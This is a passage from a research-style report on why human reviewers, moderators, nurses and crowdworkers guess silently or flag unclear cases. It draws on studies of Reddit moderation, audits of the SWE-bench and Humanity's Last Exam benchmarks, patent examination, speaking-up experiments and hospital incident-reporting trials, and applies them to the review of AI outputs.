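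The disputes between people are more relevant. Alipour and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the final decision from the comment and the subreddit's rules. The best model scored 0.61 out of 1 on undisputed human decisions. On those that people had disputed, it scored about 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. Newer models might do better, but the drop suggests that many of the disputed comments were hard to judge from the text, and that the moderators weren't just being careless. Across all disputes, trolling was about twice as common as in undisputed cases, probably because a troll's intent is hard to see in one comment. Moderators rarely disagreed about formatting rules, such as limits on title length, which are easy to check.

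When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. The paper treats this as experts correcting beginners. It could equally mean that senior moderators feel free to overrule junior ones, while junior moderators keep their objections to themselves. We can't tell from the logs which explanation is right, because the researchers counted the last decision as the correct one.

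The undisputed cases are harder to interpret. The 4.3 million decisions concerned 3.7 million comments, so most comments got only one decision. A guess on one of those comments would not show up as a disagreement, because no one else recorded a view. The logs contained a usable reason for only 594,000 comments, or 16 percent.

These moderators also differ from paid reviewers in ways that could raise or lower the dispute rate. No employer sets them an hourly target or scores their accuracy, and they help to shape their own community's norms, so they risk less by overruling a colleague than a TikTok moderator in London would. Their subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and most dealt with politics or other controversial subjects. The one-in-seven dispute rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for a vendor's own cases.

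### What developers marked when someone asked

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix real faults in software. The system reads someone's report of a fault in an open-source project and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. These tests come from the project's own fix, so they sometimes require things that the report doesn't mention. In one task, the reported fault is that a function ignores a setting called "copy". To pass, the system must make the function display a warning in the exact words that the developers chose during a discussion the system can't see.

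OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers looked for such problems in 1,699 tasks. They rated each description from 0 to 3 for how underspecified it was, and separately rated the tests for whether they would reject valid solutions. They could report any other major problem in a free-text box. Three developers rated every task, and a rating of 2 or 3 from any of them was enough to remove it.

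Under this rule, 38.3 percent of the descriptions were underspecified and 61.1 percent of the tasks had unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3 percent of the tasks overall. The rule inflates these numbers. If each developer had flagged a random 15 percent of the descriptions, the three together would have flagged 39 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was probably overzealous. Even so, developers must each have flagged at least 13 percent of descriptions on average, about twice the rate at which the raters studied by Wang and colleagues pressed "Unsure". The two jobs are very different, but the developers had to answer a direct question about clarity on every task, while the raters could ignore the "Unsure" button. Experiments give better evidence on whether people report more unclear examples when asked for them.

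The audit doesn't show that earlier reviewers had guessed, because SWE-bench's tasks came from public code records. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) comes closer to showing this. In this later audit, engineers re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks that had passed the first one. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found. OpenAI concluded that 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks, or about 82, had serious faults. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", but that name was not in the description. Another task's tests covered three problems, only one of which was in the description.

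The rate would be lower among tasks that o3 solved easily, but the 82 faulty tasks already make up 16 percent of the full set. Three developers had passed each of them in 2024, so about 246 reviews let a faulty task through. Most of these developers probably noticed nothing, since you have to imagine a different correct solution to see that a test would reject it. Others may have had doubts but rated the task 1, which counted as minor. OpenAI published the original ratings, so anyone with a list of the 82 tasks could check whether those tasks received more 1s than the rest.

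OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Besides identifying the faulty tests, OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from its training data. The SWE-bench site has a public leaderboard for the Verified set.

### Five minutes for an exam question

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions across mathematics, science, engineering and the humanities. The organisers told reviewers that they weren't expected to verify a question's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Reviewers could score a question "Unsure", but someone who skimmed a long chemical argument and saw nothing wrong could approve it without breaking the instructions.

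The organisers had also rejected any question that leading models answered correctly. This kept the exam hard, but it favoured questions with wrong official answers, because a model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong. Faulty questions therefore probably made up a larger share of what reviewers saw than of what the specialists had submitted.

The research organisation FutureHouse later used people and AI tools to check the chemistry and biology questions against published literature. It found that about 29 percent had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues estimate lower rates of expert disagreement with the answers, at 15.4 percent overall and about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25 percent if every question with even one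 dissenting expert is counted. As with SWE-bench, the share of questions judged faulty depends heavily on how many objections are required.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger re-check by experts working with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and marked the other 689, more than a quarter of the exam, as "uncertain". Each uncertain question has one label for the source of the doubt and another for the expertise needed to resolve it, which is more detail than most flagging systems require. Some questions ended up in this group because the team attempted repairs only in subjects where it could check the result reliably, such as mathematics and physics. Alibaba also builds language models, so it has some interest in finding faults in an exam that models fail. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10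 percentage points higher on the revised version.

By late 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods guide from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, listed the original exam as a "legacy" evaluation. The firm's current index uses a set called HLE-Diamond instead.

These audits mostly found wrong answers, which a reviewer can approve without guessing. They also can't show how much harm the five-minute limit did, because no comparison group had an hour per question. Patent examiners provide a better test of time pressure, since an examiner's time allowance changes over a career.

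### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A US patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application. The patent office presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner needs a reason to reject it. As Frakes and Wasserman point out, examiners who run short of time may do a limited review and grant a patent they should have refused. That patent looks the same as one granted after a thorough search.

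Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017) used promotions to study how review time affects patent examiners' decisions. Each promotion cuts an examiner's allotted hours per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent, as Wasserman told US senators in written answers. Examiners at the top grade get about half the time they would get at the lowest. The study followed individual examiners through several promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them as they moved up. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that the data covered 1.4 million applications, and that examiners at grade GS-14 had a 29 percent higher grant rate than those at GS-7.

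Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would prove little, because lenient people might be more likely to win promotion or stay in the job. Following the same examiners over time removes this problem, because an examiner's lasting temperament can't explain a change in her leniency after promotion.

Experience is a more serious rival explanation. Written Description (2014), a patent-law blog, cites earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat showing that more experienced examiners grant more patents, apparently not just because of which examiners stay. If experience were the cause, an examiner's grant rate should rise gradually within a grade, rather than jump at promotion, when the time allowance drops. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared examiners by grade and by how long they had been in it. They warn that the two effects are very hard to separate, especially in the lower grades,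 which examiners pass through quickly.

The study is good evidence that time pressure raises grant rates, though promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work. It is weaker evidence that the extra patents were mistakes, because that conclusion assumes that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average.

The effect should run in the same direction for reviewers of AI outputs wherever one verdict is easier to give than the others, but its size won't carry over, because these reviewers have minutes or seconds where examiners have hours. A client could make the same comparison with its own records by checking whether each reviewer ticks "helpful" more often after her hourly target goes up.

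### When repeated ratings expose guesses

A client might think that silent guesses do no harm as long as several people rate each item, because differences between their guesses will show which cases are unclear even if nobody flags them.

This can work if reviewers guess independently and have no common preference. Suppose an item has two possible labels and the guidelines don't settle which one applies. The table gives the chance that all the reviewers choose the same label, which would hide the problem from anyone who looks only for disagreement.

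| How reviewers choose | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like a coin toss | 100% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 80 percent lean towards one label | 100% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 95 percent lean towards one label | 100% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| All follow the same unwritten rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If reviewers guess on unclear items as if tossing a coin, three reviewers will disagree on most of those items and five will disagree on nearly all. When most reviewers lean toward the same answer, even ten can all agree more often than not. If every reviewer follows the same rule for guessing, extra ratings won't reveal which items are unclear.

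Time pressure can strengthen a shared default, as it seems to have done among patent examiners. Language models may share defaults too, since Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the models tended to agree with one another more than people did.

Even independent guesses can be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 items are unclear, and three reviewers rate every item, guessing at random between two labels on the unclear ones. They will disagree on about 150 of the unclear items. If each reviewer also mislabels 5 percent of the clear items, they will disagree on about 1,400 of those. Only about one in ten disputed items is then unclear, and a manager who samples a few may reasonably conclude that the reviewers need to be more careful. A one-line note on any of the 150 would save her much of the search for unclear items.

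A majority vote discards some of the remaining evidence. If a third of developers would notice a particular fault in a SWE-bench task, there is a 26 percent chance that at least two out of three will flag it, and a 70 percent chance that at least one will. This is a good argument for OpenAI's rule of acting on a single objection, at least when throwing out a sound task does little harm. But all three developers missed the faults in the 82 tasks, so the rule doesn't help with problems that are hard for everyone to see.

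### The rate that is still missing

None of these studies measures how often paid reviewers of AI outputs guess silently. To measure that, a researcher would have to know which items were unclear, whether the reviewer noticed, and whether she had a way to flag them. The Reddit logs record volunteers' decisions but not their doubts. OpenAI's second audit found faulty tasks that reviewers had passed, but didn't establish what those reviewers had thought. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators were students on a course whose instructions invited personal interpretations, so they had no gap in the rules to report.

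A single industry-wide rate of guessing would probably mean little, because a developer who has to rate the clarity of every task has far more opportunity to report a doubt than a moderator with 21 seconds per video. It would be more useful to know how the rate changes when a client gives the same reviewers more time or an easier way to flag.

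## Laboratory and online experiments

Experiments that randomly assign people to conditions can show what causes them to speak up, which fieldwork and surveys mostly can't. Nobody seems to have run one on whether paid reviewers of AI outputs flag unclear cases. But researchers have put nurses, medical students and online workers in situations where something was missing, wrong or unclear, and varied the conditions to see who would mention it.

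### Two missing supplies

The nurses whom Tucker and Edmondson observed nearly always worked around shortages without addressing the cause. In *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees’ Response to Operational Failures*, Tucker (2016) tested whether the design of the work could change that. She had hospital nurses give medication in a simulation without telling them that two of the supplies they needed were missing. Both were available from a small satellite pharmacy, and she randomly assigned half of the nurses to work near it and half to work far from it. She also made available other supplies that would work but were risky and against policy to use.

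Nurses who were far from the pharmacy were more likely to suggest an improvement but less likely to work around the shortage in a permitted way. This makes sense because a long walk gives a nurse more reason to want the shortage fixed and also makes the forbidden supplies more tempting.

Those supplies could do serious harm. A 2013 blog post, *Anita Tucker of Harvard Business School tests how nurses handle mistakes*, describes a pilot of the experiment. One patient's medication was missing, and the nurse could borrow some from a patient who didn't need it yet. For another task, she could use a syringe with different markings if she converted the dose to another unit. Only 36 percent of the nurses worked around the problems successfully. The rest refused to try or got it wrong, and some doses were ten times too large. This mistake is easy to make with insulin. Standard insulin contains 100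 units per millilitre, so a dose of 10 units is 0.1 millilitres, and a nurse who draws up a whole millilitre gives ten times too much.

In a second experiment, Tucker also varied how easily nurses could reach the "process owner", the person responsible for the process that had failed. Among nurses in the difficult condition, those with easy access used permitted workarounds more often than those without it. She concludes that hospitals can learn more about failures by deliberately making them hard to work around, as long as staff can easily reach the process owner.

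A client could easily misapply this advice. The long walk made the permitted workaround harder, but the forbidden supplies were available to everyone, so Tucker didn't test the effect of making the forbidden route harder. For a rater with the lisinopril item, asking a pharmacist is like walking to the pharmacy, and guessing is like using the wrong syringe. Google made a similar change when it stopped letting its Gemini raters skip technical prompts but left guessing as easy as before. If raters behave like Tucker's nurses, such a change would lead to more complaints about the guidelines and more guesses, unless raters could quickly reach someone who knew the subject.

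Tucker's earlier accounts also describe a third change, with less consistent results. In *Fostering Organizational Learning* (Tucker, 2012), a working paper on the same line of experiments, two of three changes to the work led nurses to do more to prevent problems. *Work Design Drivers of Organizational Learning about Operational Failures* (Tucker, 2014), a seminar abstract, lists three changes based on the Andon cord, which factory workers pull to call for help: blocking workarounds, providing a support person, and teaching nurses to see failures as waste. In this account, each change helped in its own way, and teaching led to suggestions even when workarounds weren't blocked. The 2016 paper concentrates on difficulty and access, so the evidence for them is stronger than for teaching.

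### What the senior person says

Easy access to someone in charge may not help much if that person doesn't want questions. For *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues taught 55 medical students to burn, then cut, on a surgery simulator. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated keyhole operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged 28 students with scripted lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time."

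The surgeon later told each student to cut without burning first. The researchers counted a student as speaking up only if she questioned the instruction and didn't cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students spoke up (82 percent), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30 percent). The groups were small, so the true difference could be about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 points would be a large effect for a few sentences.

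Barzallo Salazar and colleagues conclude that discouragement makes trainees speak up less. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of encouragement, because it had no group whose surgeon said nothing either way. If discouragement caused most of the difference, a vendor would gain a lot by stopping supervisors from telling raters to "just get the numbers done", as one supervisor at GlobalLogic did, but little by adding friendly slogans.

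The students also knew that the instruction was wrong, since they had just learned the correct sequence. A rater who notices two conflicting rules is less sure that the instructions are wrong, and she may suspect that everyone else knows which rule takes priority. An invitation to ask could therefore matter more to her than it did to the students.

### Training people to speak up

Hospitals have more often tried to change how junior staff behave. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) covers 14 attempts to make healthcare staff more willing to speak up, most of which included teaching. The results were mixed.

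Two studies taught anaesthetists techniques for speaking up and then gave them reasons to use the techniques in simulated operations. Pian-Smith and colleagues found an improvement, but it is hard to interpret because they had told participants that there would be chances to practise speaking up, and had expected much higher scores for that reason. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a randomised experiment with experienced anaesthetists that found no significant change. Only a quarter of its participants challenged a fellow anaesthetist, according to O'Donovan and McAuliffe. In both studies, people were also less likely to speak up to a circulating nurse, who supports the team from outside the sterile area. Low rank therefore can't fully explain the silence, because these specialists kept quiet in front of a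 colleague or a nurse.

Training sometimes changed what people said about themselves more than what they did. O'Connor and colleagues showed interns videos of senior doctors recalling times as interns when they had found it hard to be assertive. There was some evidence that the interns' attitudes improved afterwards, but no significant improvement in how they dealt with actors playing patients. In a study by Johnson and Kimsey, 78 percent of participants believed after an assertiveness course that they could better question people in authority. They may have been right, but they would also have known what answer the organisers hoped for.

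Other training studies had better results. Thomas and colleagues found that, in a simulated resuscitation, trained teams asked more questions and asserted themselves more than a control group did. Sayre and colleagues showed nurses videos of their own senior staff saying they expected and supported speaking up, then had the nurses draw up action plans. The nurses' scores on a survey about speaking up rose, while a control group's did not. The message from senior staff may have mattered more than the teaching.

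O'Donovan and McAuliffe doubt that education alone can change such deeply rooted behaviour, and they call for more objective measures. The surgical experiment gives a vendor better reason to start with what team leads say when someone asks a question than with a course, though a course would be easy to arrange.

Reporting incidents is closer to flagging than challenging a surgeon is, but only one study in the review aimed mainly to get staff to report. Coyle and colleagues used a dramatised incident, case studies and a series of conferences, and found no significant overall change in attitudes or behaviour. People who attended more of the conferences changed more. The conferences may have caused this, or people who already cared about reporting may have attended more of them.

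### Paying people not to answer

Researchers can change the payoffs directly in experiments with online workers. Shah and Zhou derived a pay rule that gives workers a reason to skip a question when they are unsure, and tested it on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, including image labelling and speech recognition. Each task was completed 105 times, for a total of 945, with workers split equally among three conditions. In the first, 35 workers saw an ordinary form and earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. Another 35 had an "I'm not sure" option and the skip-based pay, and a further 35 could also mark how confident they were in each answer.

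Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on those they answered, and the total cost was similar or lower in most tasks. The error rate may have fallen because workers skipped hard questions, not because they answered any question more accurately. Suppose a worker gets 5 percent of 80 easy questions wrong and 45 percent of 20 hard ones. If she answers everything, she makes 13 errors in 100 questions, an error rate of 13 percent. If she skips the hard ones, she makes 4 errors in 80, a rate of 5 percent.

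Skipping can still improve the final labels when several people see each question, because guessers no longer outvote people who know the answer. Shah and Zhou simulated one pattern in which a worker is equally likely to know the answer or to toss a coin. With three workers and a majority vote, about 16 percent of the final labels would be wrong. If the coin-tossers skip, about 6 percent would be wrong, all on questions that everyone skipped, where the client had to pick a label at random. In their simulations, skipping also helped when workers misjudged how confident they should be.

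Workers with the ordinary form had neither the new pay rule nor a skip option, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the money. Shah and Zhou didn't expect moderate changes in the amounts to make much difference, because workers did only a few tasks under the scheme and could earn at most a few dollars. If they are right, the skip option and its explanation may account for much of the improvement, and a client could get some of the benefit without a complicated pay formula.

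The version with confidence levels resembles flagging more than skipping does, because the client gets an answer and learns that the worker had doubts. Workers' more confident answers were more often correct. But every question, such as whether a photo showed the Golden Gate Bridge, had a definite answer, and a confidence level doesn't record why a worker was unsure.

*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) cites another test, a 2015 experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which an "unsure" option improved label quality. It also explains that the client has to pay for "unsure" answers to keep workers honest, so the same budget buys fewer labels. At 50 cents an item, $500 pays for 1,000 labels, but only 800 if workers choose "unsure" for a fifth of the items and get the full fee.

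The client can't avoid the extra cost by paying only for correct answers. Shah and Zhou prove that if workers with no correct answers always get the minimum payment, a worker who isn't sure of any answer has no reason to skip every question. Whether the cost is worth it depends largely on whether workers also say why they are unsure.

### Asking workers to edit the instructions

*Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) presents software that collects those reasons. Workers first label a sample of items, and the software picks out the ones that look confusing, for example because people disagreed. Other workers then decide whether each of these items could have more than one correct answer under the current instructions. If so, they write a rule that would settle the item, and if not, they turn it into a test question with the right answer and an explanation. The software groups the suggestions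 by topic, and the client uses them to rewrite the instructions.

The two follow-up jobs take about the same effort, so nobody saves time by calling an unclear item clear. In the payoff model, this removes the extra time a flag takes.

Asking for a rule also worked better than asking for an explanation. When Bragg and colleagues asked workers to explain what was ambiguous, the workers often wrote long answers that mostly missed the point. When similar workers had to add a line to the instructions, several wrote something as short as "is a toy bird". This is some evidence that a compulsory "suggested fix" doesn't put people off. However, Sprout's workers earned money for their suggestions, and the instructions didn't come from their boss. Compulsory feedback failed in a project by Alonso and colleagues, cited in *In Search of Ambiguity*. Many workers wrote unhelpful text, so the researchers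 made feedback optional.

Sprout can also find some conflicts that no individual worker notices. Sometimes several workers said an item was perfectly clear but gave different answers, and Bragg and colleagues treat these items as ambiguous too. Software that checked only for disagreement would miss items on which all the workers guessed the same answer. They avoided this in their own test by having three workers examine all 300 items in each task, which cost $45 for the picture task at 5 cents per image per worker.

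The evidence that Sprout improves instructions is weak. Eleven people, nearly all graduate students, had 18 minutes per task to write guidelines for recognising pictures of cars and websites about travel. They used Sprout for one task and a tool that had them sort the items themselves for the other. Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, then rated the guidelines from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had produced them. For cars, one expert's ratings averaged 4.0 with Sprout and 2.8 with the other tool, and the second expert's averaged 3.2 and 2.0. Neither expert found any difference for travel. With so few people, the result for cars could easily be due to chance.

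Bragg and colleagues couldn't measure the accuracy of labels because each participant had a different idea of what should count as a car. *Prototype Tasks* partly fills this gap with a field experiment in which clients published a few sample tasks, read the workers' feedback and revised the design. The revised tasks produced better work than the originals. This suggests that some low-quality work was the clients' fault, though it doesn't show which kind of feedback helped.

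Most participants preferred Sprout. One wanted to begin without it, so that workers' suggestions wouldn't influence her idea of the task. Her concern is reasonable when a client doesn't yet know what it wants, since a popular suggestion could then become the policy simply because it came first.

### Searching for gaps before the work starts

*In Search of Ambiguity* describes a method in which workers are paid to look for unclear items, whereas the projects described so far wait for them to turn up. In the first stage, workers read a draft question, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and search the internet for a picture for which the answer is unclear. They add a short tag, such as "toy dog". In the second stage, the client chooses some of the pictures and decides how each should be labeled. The software then adds these decisions to the guidelines, and in the third stage other workers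 label the real data.

When workers are paid to look for unclear items, finding one completes their task instead of holding it up, as it would in an ordinary review queue. They don't have to admit ignorance or interrupt anyone.

The searchers found cases that the researchers hadn't thought of. One submitted a picture of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", which puzzled the researchers until they learned that breeders use this term for small dogs. Another sent a picture of the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter, which looked like spam. A client in a hurry might have rejected both and perhaps refused to pay.

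Searchers also needed guidance. In early trials, some sent pictures that were ambiguous but had nothing to do with dogs. Even after the researchers improved the instructions, only 9 of 15 workers who searched alone sent a suitable example, and 4 of the examples were both new and useful. When workers could see what earlier ones had found, 14 of 15 sent a suitable example, and 5 of the examples were both new and useful. Seeing earlier examples helped workers understand the task, but one more new and useful example is too small a difference to mean much.

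To measure the effect on labels, the researchers gave three questions two possible meanings each, one usually less obvious than the other. Nine workers labelled each picture under each version of the guidelines. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| Question and what the client wanted | No examples | Random examples | Tags with rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog": real dogs only | 75.6 | 83.0 | 91.0 |
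| "Dog": also wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 91.0 |
| "Fake dog": animals easily mistaken for dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| "Fake dog": toys, statues and similar objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 87.0 |
| "Toy dog": small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 91.0 |
| "Toy dog": children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 96.9 |
| Average | 72.4 | 78.1 | 89.3 |

Compared with random examples, the rulings cut the average error rate from 22 to 11 percent. They helped most where the client wanted something workers wouldn't have guessed, and made almost no difference for children's toys, where the obvious reading was correct. Showing the pictures, with or without the tags, also worked, but the tags alone did slightly better on average, perhaps because a tag describes a whole class of cases, while workers can read too much into the details of one picture.

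Some rulings also helped workers label cases that the rulings didn't mention. In the task that counted wolves and foxes as dogs, the guidelines excluded robot dogs but didn't mention stuffed toys. Accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22 percent with random examples to 100 percent with tags. Accuracy on wolves and foxes rose from 15 to 74 percent, so workers can still make errors after a ruling if they also need to know what a fox looks like.

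The same experiment supports the earlier warning about relying on repeated ratings. In two of the six tasks, workers given random examples labelled only about 42 percent of the ambiguous pictures correctly, and the majority vote of nine workers was wrong.

These gains are probably larger than a working project would see. The researchers played the client, so they knew what they wanted and could rule on unclear cases immediately. A company whose safety and helpfulness teams disagree about medication doses would have to settle that dispute before ruling. The researchers also used the search stage to help choose the ambiguous pictures in the test set, so the rulings fitted the test unusually well. Still, the experiment measured the labels themselves rather than opinions about them, and the largest improvements are too big to dismiss.

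### Volunteers, strangers and short sessions

People in experiments probably speak up more than they would at work. In Tucker's pilot, according to *Anita Tucker nurse study #2* (2013), 92 percent of the nurses mentioned the problems, and roughly 30 percent of all the nurses did so to improve the process. On real wards, Tucker and Edmondson saw nurses address the cause of only 7 percent of problems. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a share of nurses and the other is a share of problems. But a nurse in a simulation has fewer patients waiting and knows that somebody is interested in what she does.

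Even under these conditions, most of the nurses who spoke up wanted to solve their own immediate problem or explain why they hadn't finished the task. A vendor that counts every question as a useful flag would overstate how well its reporting system works.

Being watched affects everyone in an experiment, so the difference between two groups is more reliable than the rate in either. The lack of career risk is harder to allow for, because a medical student who contradicts a surgeon in a simulation won't have to work with him for the next two years. If the students had more to lose, both groups might have kept quiet, which would shrink the effect of an encouraging script. Or encouragement might matter more because the risk is real. We can't tell which from Barzallo Salazar and colleagues' experiment.

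Short sessions also leave out habit. Someone who labels ten pictures of dogs has no time to develop the routines that Lipsky described, and a new button gets attention partly because it is new. Payment schemes may also work differently over months. Shah and Zhou expect their formula to matter more in the long run, because workers or bloggers would look for ways to exploit a badly designed scheme. That is plausible, but their experiments were too short to show it.

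Many online workers do jobs that resemble reviewing AI outputs more closely than nursing does. They judge items on a screen for a client they never meet, who can reject their work. The tasks were much easier, though. Recognising a stuffed dog doesn't require specialist knowledge such as pharmacology, and people can label it in seconds once they have a ruling. Longer chatbot answers could combine several unclear points, and a ruling on one might leave the others open.

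### Four ways to get more flags

The experiments suggest four changes a client could make. It could make answering without flagging take more effort, make someone with authority easy to reach, pay for flags, or make finding unclear cases a separate job. These changes differ most in how much they help a reviewer who hasn't noticed that anything is unclear.

| Change | In the lisinopril case | If the rater misses the conflict | Main risk |
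|---|---|---|---|
| More effort for a silent answer | The form asks which rule supports the label | She may find the second rule while looking for the first | It slows down clear items too |
| A person within reach | A policy specialist answers questions during the shift | No help | Too many questions for one person |
| Pay for the flag | A flag with a reason earns the full fee | No help | Flags on items that are clear |
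| Ambiguity as the task | A few raters look for conflicting rules before labelling starts | Someone else may have found it already | Effort spent on cases that never occur |

Adding effort is harder to do well in AI review than in Tucker's simulation. In the simulation, a trip to the pharmacy was necessary only when a supply was missing, but review software usually can't identify the unclear items, so it would have to slow down the review of every item. If 20 reviewers each complete 30 items an hour and take ten seconds per item to name a rule, they spend a combined 100 minutes of each hour naming rules, or about 8 percent of their working time. If one item in 200 is unclear, 597 of those 600 delays are on clear items. Reviewers would soon learn to name the same rule every time, much as nurses gave "it won't scan" as the reason for most of their overrides.

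Giving reviewers someone they can easily reach is more likely to help, because they can ask instead of guessing, and nobody without a question is delayed. Tucker's second experiment suggests that this matters most where the approved way of raising a question is otherwise difficult, as it is in most outsourced review. The surgical experiment suggests that the person's manner matters too. A polite specialist who can't change the guidelines would get reviewers through their shifts, but the same questions would keep coming back.

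None of these experiments paid for a flag that gave a reason. Shah and Zhou paid for skips, and Sprout paid the same for a rule as for a test question. Sprout's arrangement looks safer for a client worried about needless flags, because saying "unclear" earns no more than saying "clear". It would be easy to copy on a sample of chatbot answers. Three raters could each examine 300 answers and, for each one, write either the missing rule or a short explanation of why the existing rules settle it. Chatbot answers take longer to read than pictures, so the check would cost much more than $45, but the client would pay for it only once per version of the guidelines.

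Searching the guidelines for ambiguity before labeling starts has the best evidence of an effect on labels, and it suits rare conflicts that a small pilot would miss. Someone trying to break the guidelines can compare the rule about specific answers with the rule about medication doses and write the lisinopril question herself, without waiting for it to appear. She won't think of everything users will ask, so the people who label real conversations still need a quick way to flag what she missed.

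## Field trials in hospitals and reporting schemes

Hospitals have tried for decades to get staff to report more incidents, and some have counted the reports over months of ordinary work. These counts avoid a weakness of the laboratory experiments, where people knew they were being watched for a short session. But very few hospitals also counted reports from similar staff who carried on as before, so it is often hard to tell how much of an increase the hospital's efforts caused.

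### Seventeen increases out of seventeen

*Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care* (Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues, 2012) is a review for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. It was limited to randomised trials, before-and-after studies with a control group, and studies that measured reporting at many points before and after a change. Only four studies qualified, and none were randomised. Reporting rose significantly in the one with a control group. Of the three that tracked reports over time, one showed a significant increase, but only from the ninth month, and the other two showed no significant increase.

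Parmelli and colleagues judged the studies too limited to support any conclusion for clinical practice. Cochrane's short summary, *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, gives the same conclusion. The review shows that hospitals had rarely tested such changes well, not that the changes fail. Given the nine-month delay, a vendor that tried a new flag button for four weeks could miss an effect that grows as reviewers see their flags answered.

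The evidence looks much more positive under looser inclusion criteria. Gleeson, Dalton and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to improve reporting of medication errors in hospitals*, found 17 studies published up to the end of 2018, and reporting rose in every one. Fifteen only compared the same staff before and after a change. Such uniform results are a little suspicious, because a hospital has less reason to publish when its new form makes no difference. Twelve studies also changed several things at once, so even if an increase was real, we can't tell which change caused it.

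The studies cast some doubt on the idea that reporting has to be anonymous. Three of the reporting systems asked staff for their names, and the table compares them with three of the anonymous ones.

| Where | Reporter gave a name | Reports a month before | Reports a month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US community hospital | Yes | 14.3 | 72.5 |
| US university medical centre | Yes | 6.7 | 37.3 |
| UK psychiatric hospital | Yes | 1.4 | 18.6 |
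| US university hospital | No | 23.7 | 31.4 |
| US children's critical care centre | No | 4.5 | 27.3 |
| Irish university hospital | No | 31.7 | 75.4 |

Reports rose at least fivefold at each hospital that asked for names. At the community hospital, the person involved in the error even had to get a team leader to sign the form. That hospital also sent reporters a thank-you note and a gift card, which may explain some of its increase. Managers may also be more willing to ask for names when their staff already trust them. But names let whoever receives an unclear report ask the reporter what it means. A one-line flag about a guideline will often need the same follow-up.

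### Twenty units in South Australia

Only one study in the review by Gleeson and colleagues had a control group. Evans and colleagues based that trial on their survey of South Australian doctors and nurses. The trial is probably also the controlled study in the Cochrane review, since the design, the new reporting system and the significant result all match.

The trial covered 20 units at six hospitals. For 40 weeks, ten of the units had a package of changes designed to address the complaints in the survey. Posters, a manual and short talks explained what to report. Staff could fill in a one-page form instead of the old three-page one, or phone a nurse at any hour and dictate the report, and they could leave out their names. Reports now went first to a patient safety manager, because staff had worried that some nurse managers used reports against them. Staff learned what had come of the reports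 through newsletters and meetings.

Gleeson and colleagues give the reporting rates before and after, per 10,000 days of occupied beds:

| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with the package | 82.8 | 189.6 | 106.8 |
| Comparison units | 54.5 | 101.0 | 46.5 |

Reporting nearly doubled in units that did not receive the package. A simple before-and-after study would have attributed all 106.8 extra reports to the package, but the comparison with these units suggests that it produced about 60. The rest may have come from other safety training in the state, or from staff who worked in both kinds of unit and took the new habits with them. If something similar happened in the other hospital studies, many of their reported increases overstate the effect of the interventions.

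The trial assigned units at random only at the two regional hospitals, and the units that got the package already reported more on the wards at the start. Despite these weaknesses, its estimate is as good as any in this literature.

The effect differed by profession and by place. On the wards, nurses filed about 59 more reports per 10,000 bed days than expected from the comparison, while doctors showed no clear change. In emergency departments, doctors filed about 9.5 more reports per 10,000 visits, while nurses showed no clear change. Reporting did not improve in intensive care. Doctors still filed only 57 of the 1,275 reports from the units with the package. A vendor might likewise find that a new flag form increases flagging among its generalist raters but not among its specialists.

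Evans and colleagues also looked at what the reports were about, which most such studies neglect. Reports of patient falls doubled, but their share of all reports dropped from 36 to 24 percent because staff had begun to report more problems with documentation, treatment and aggression. Hospitals already know a lot about falls, so the extra reports on these other problems probably gave them new information. The increase in reports also made more work for managers, who got no extra time or money to act on them. The trial didn't measure how many problems they fixed.

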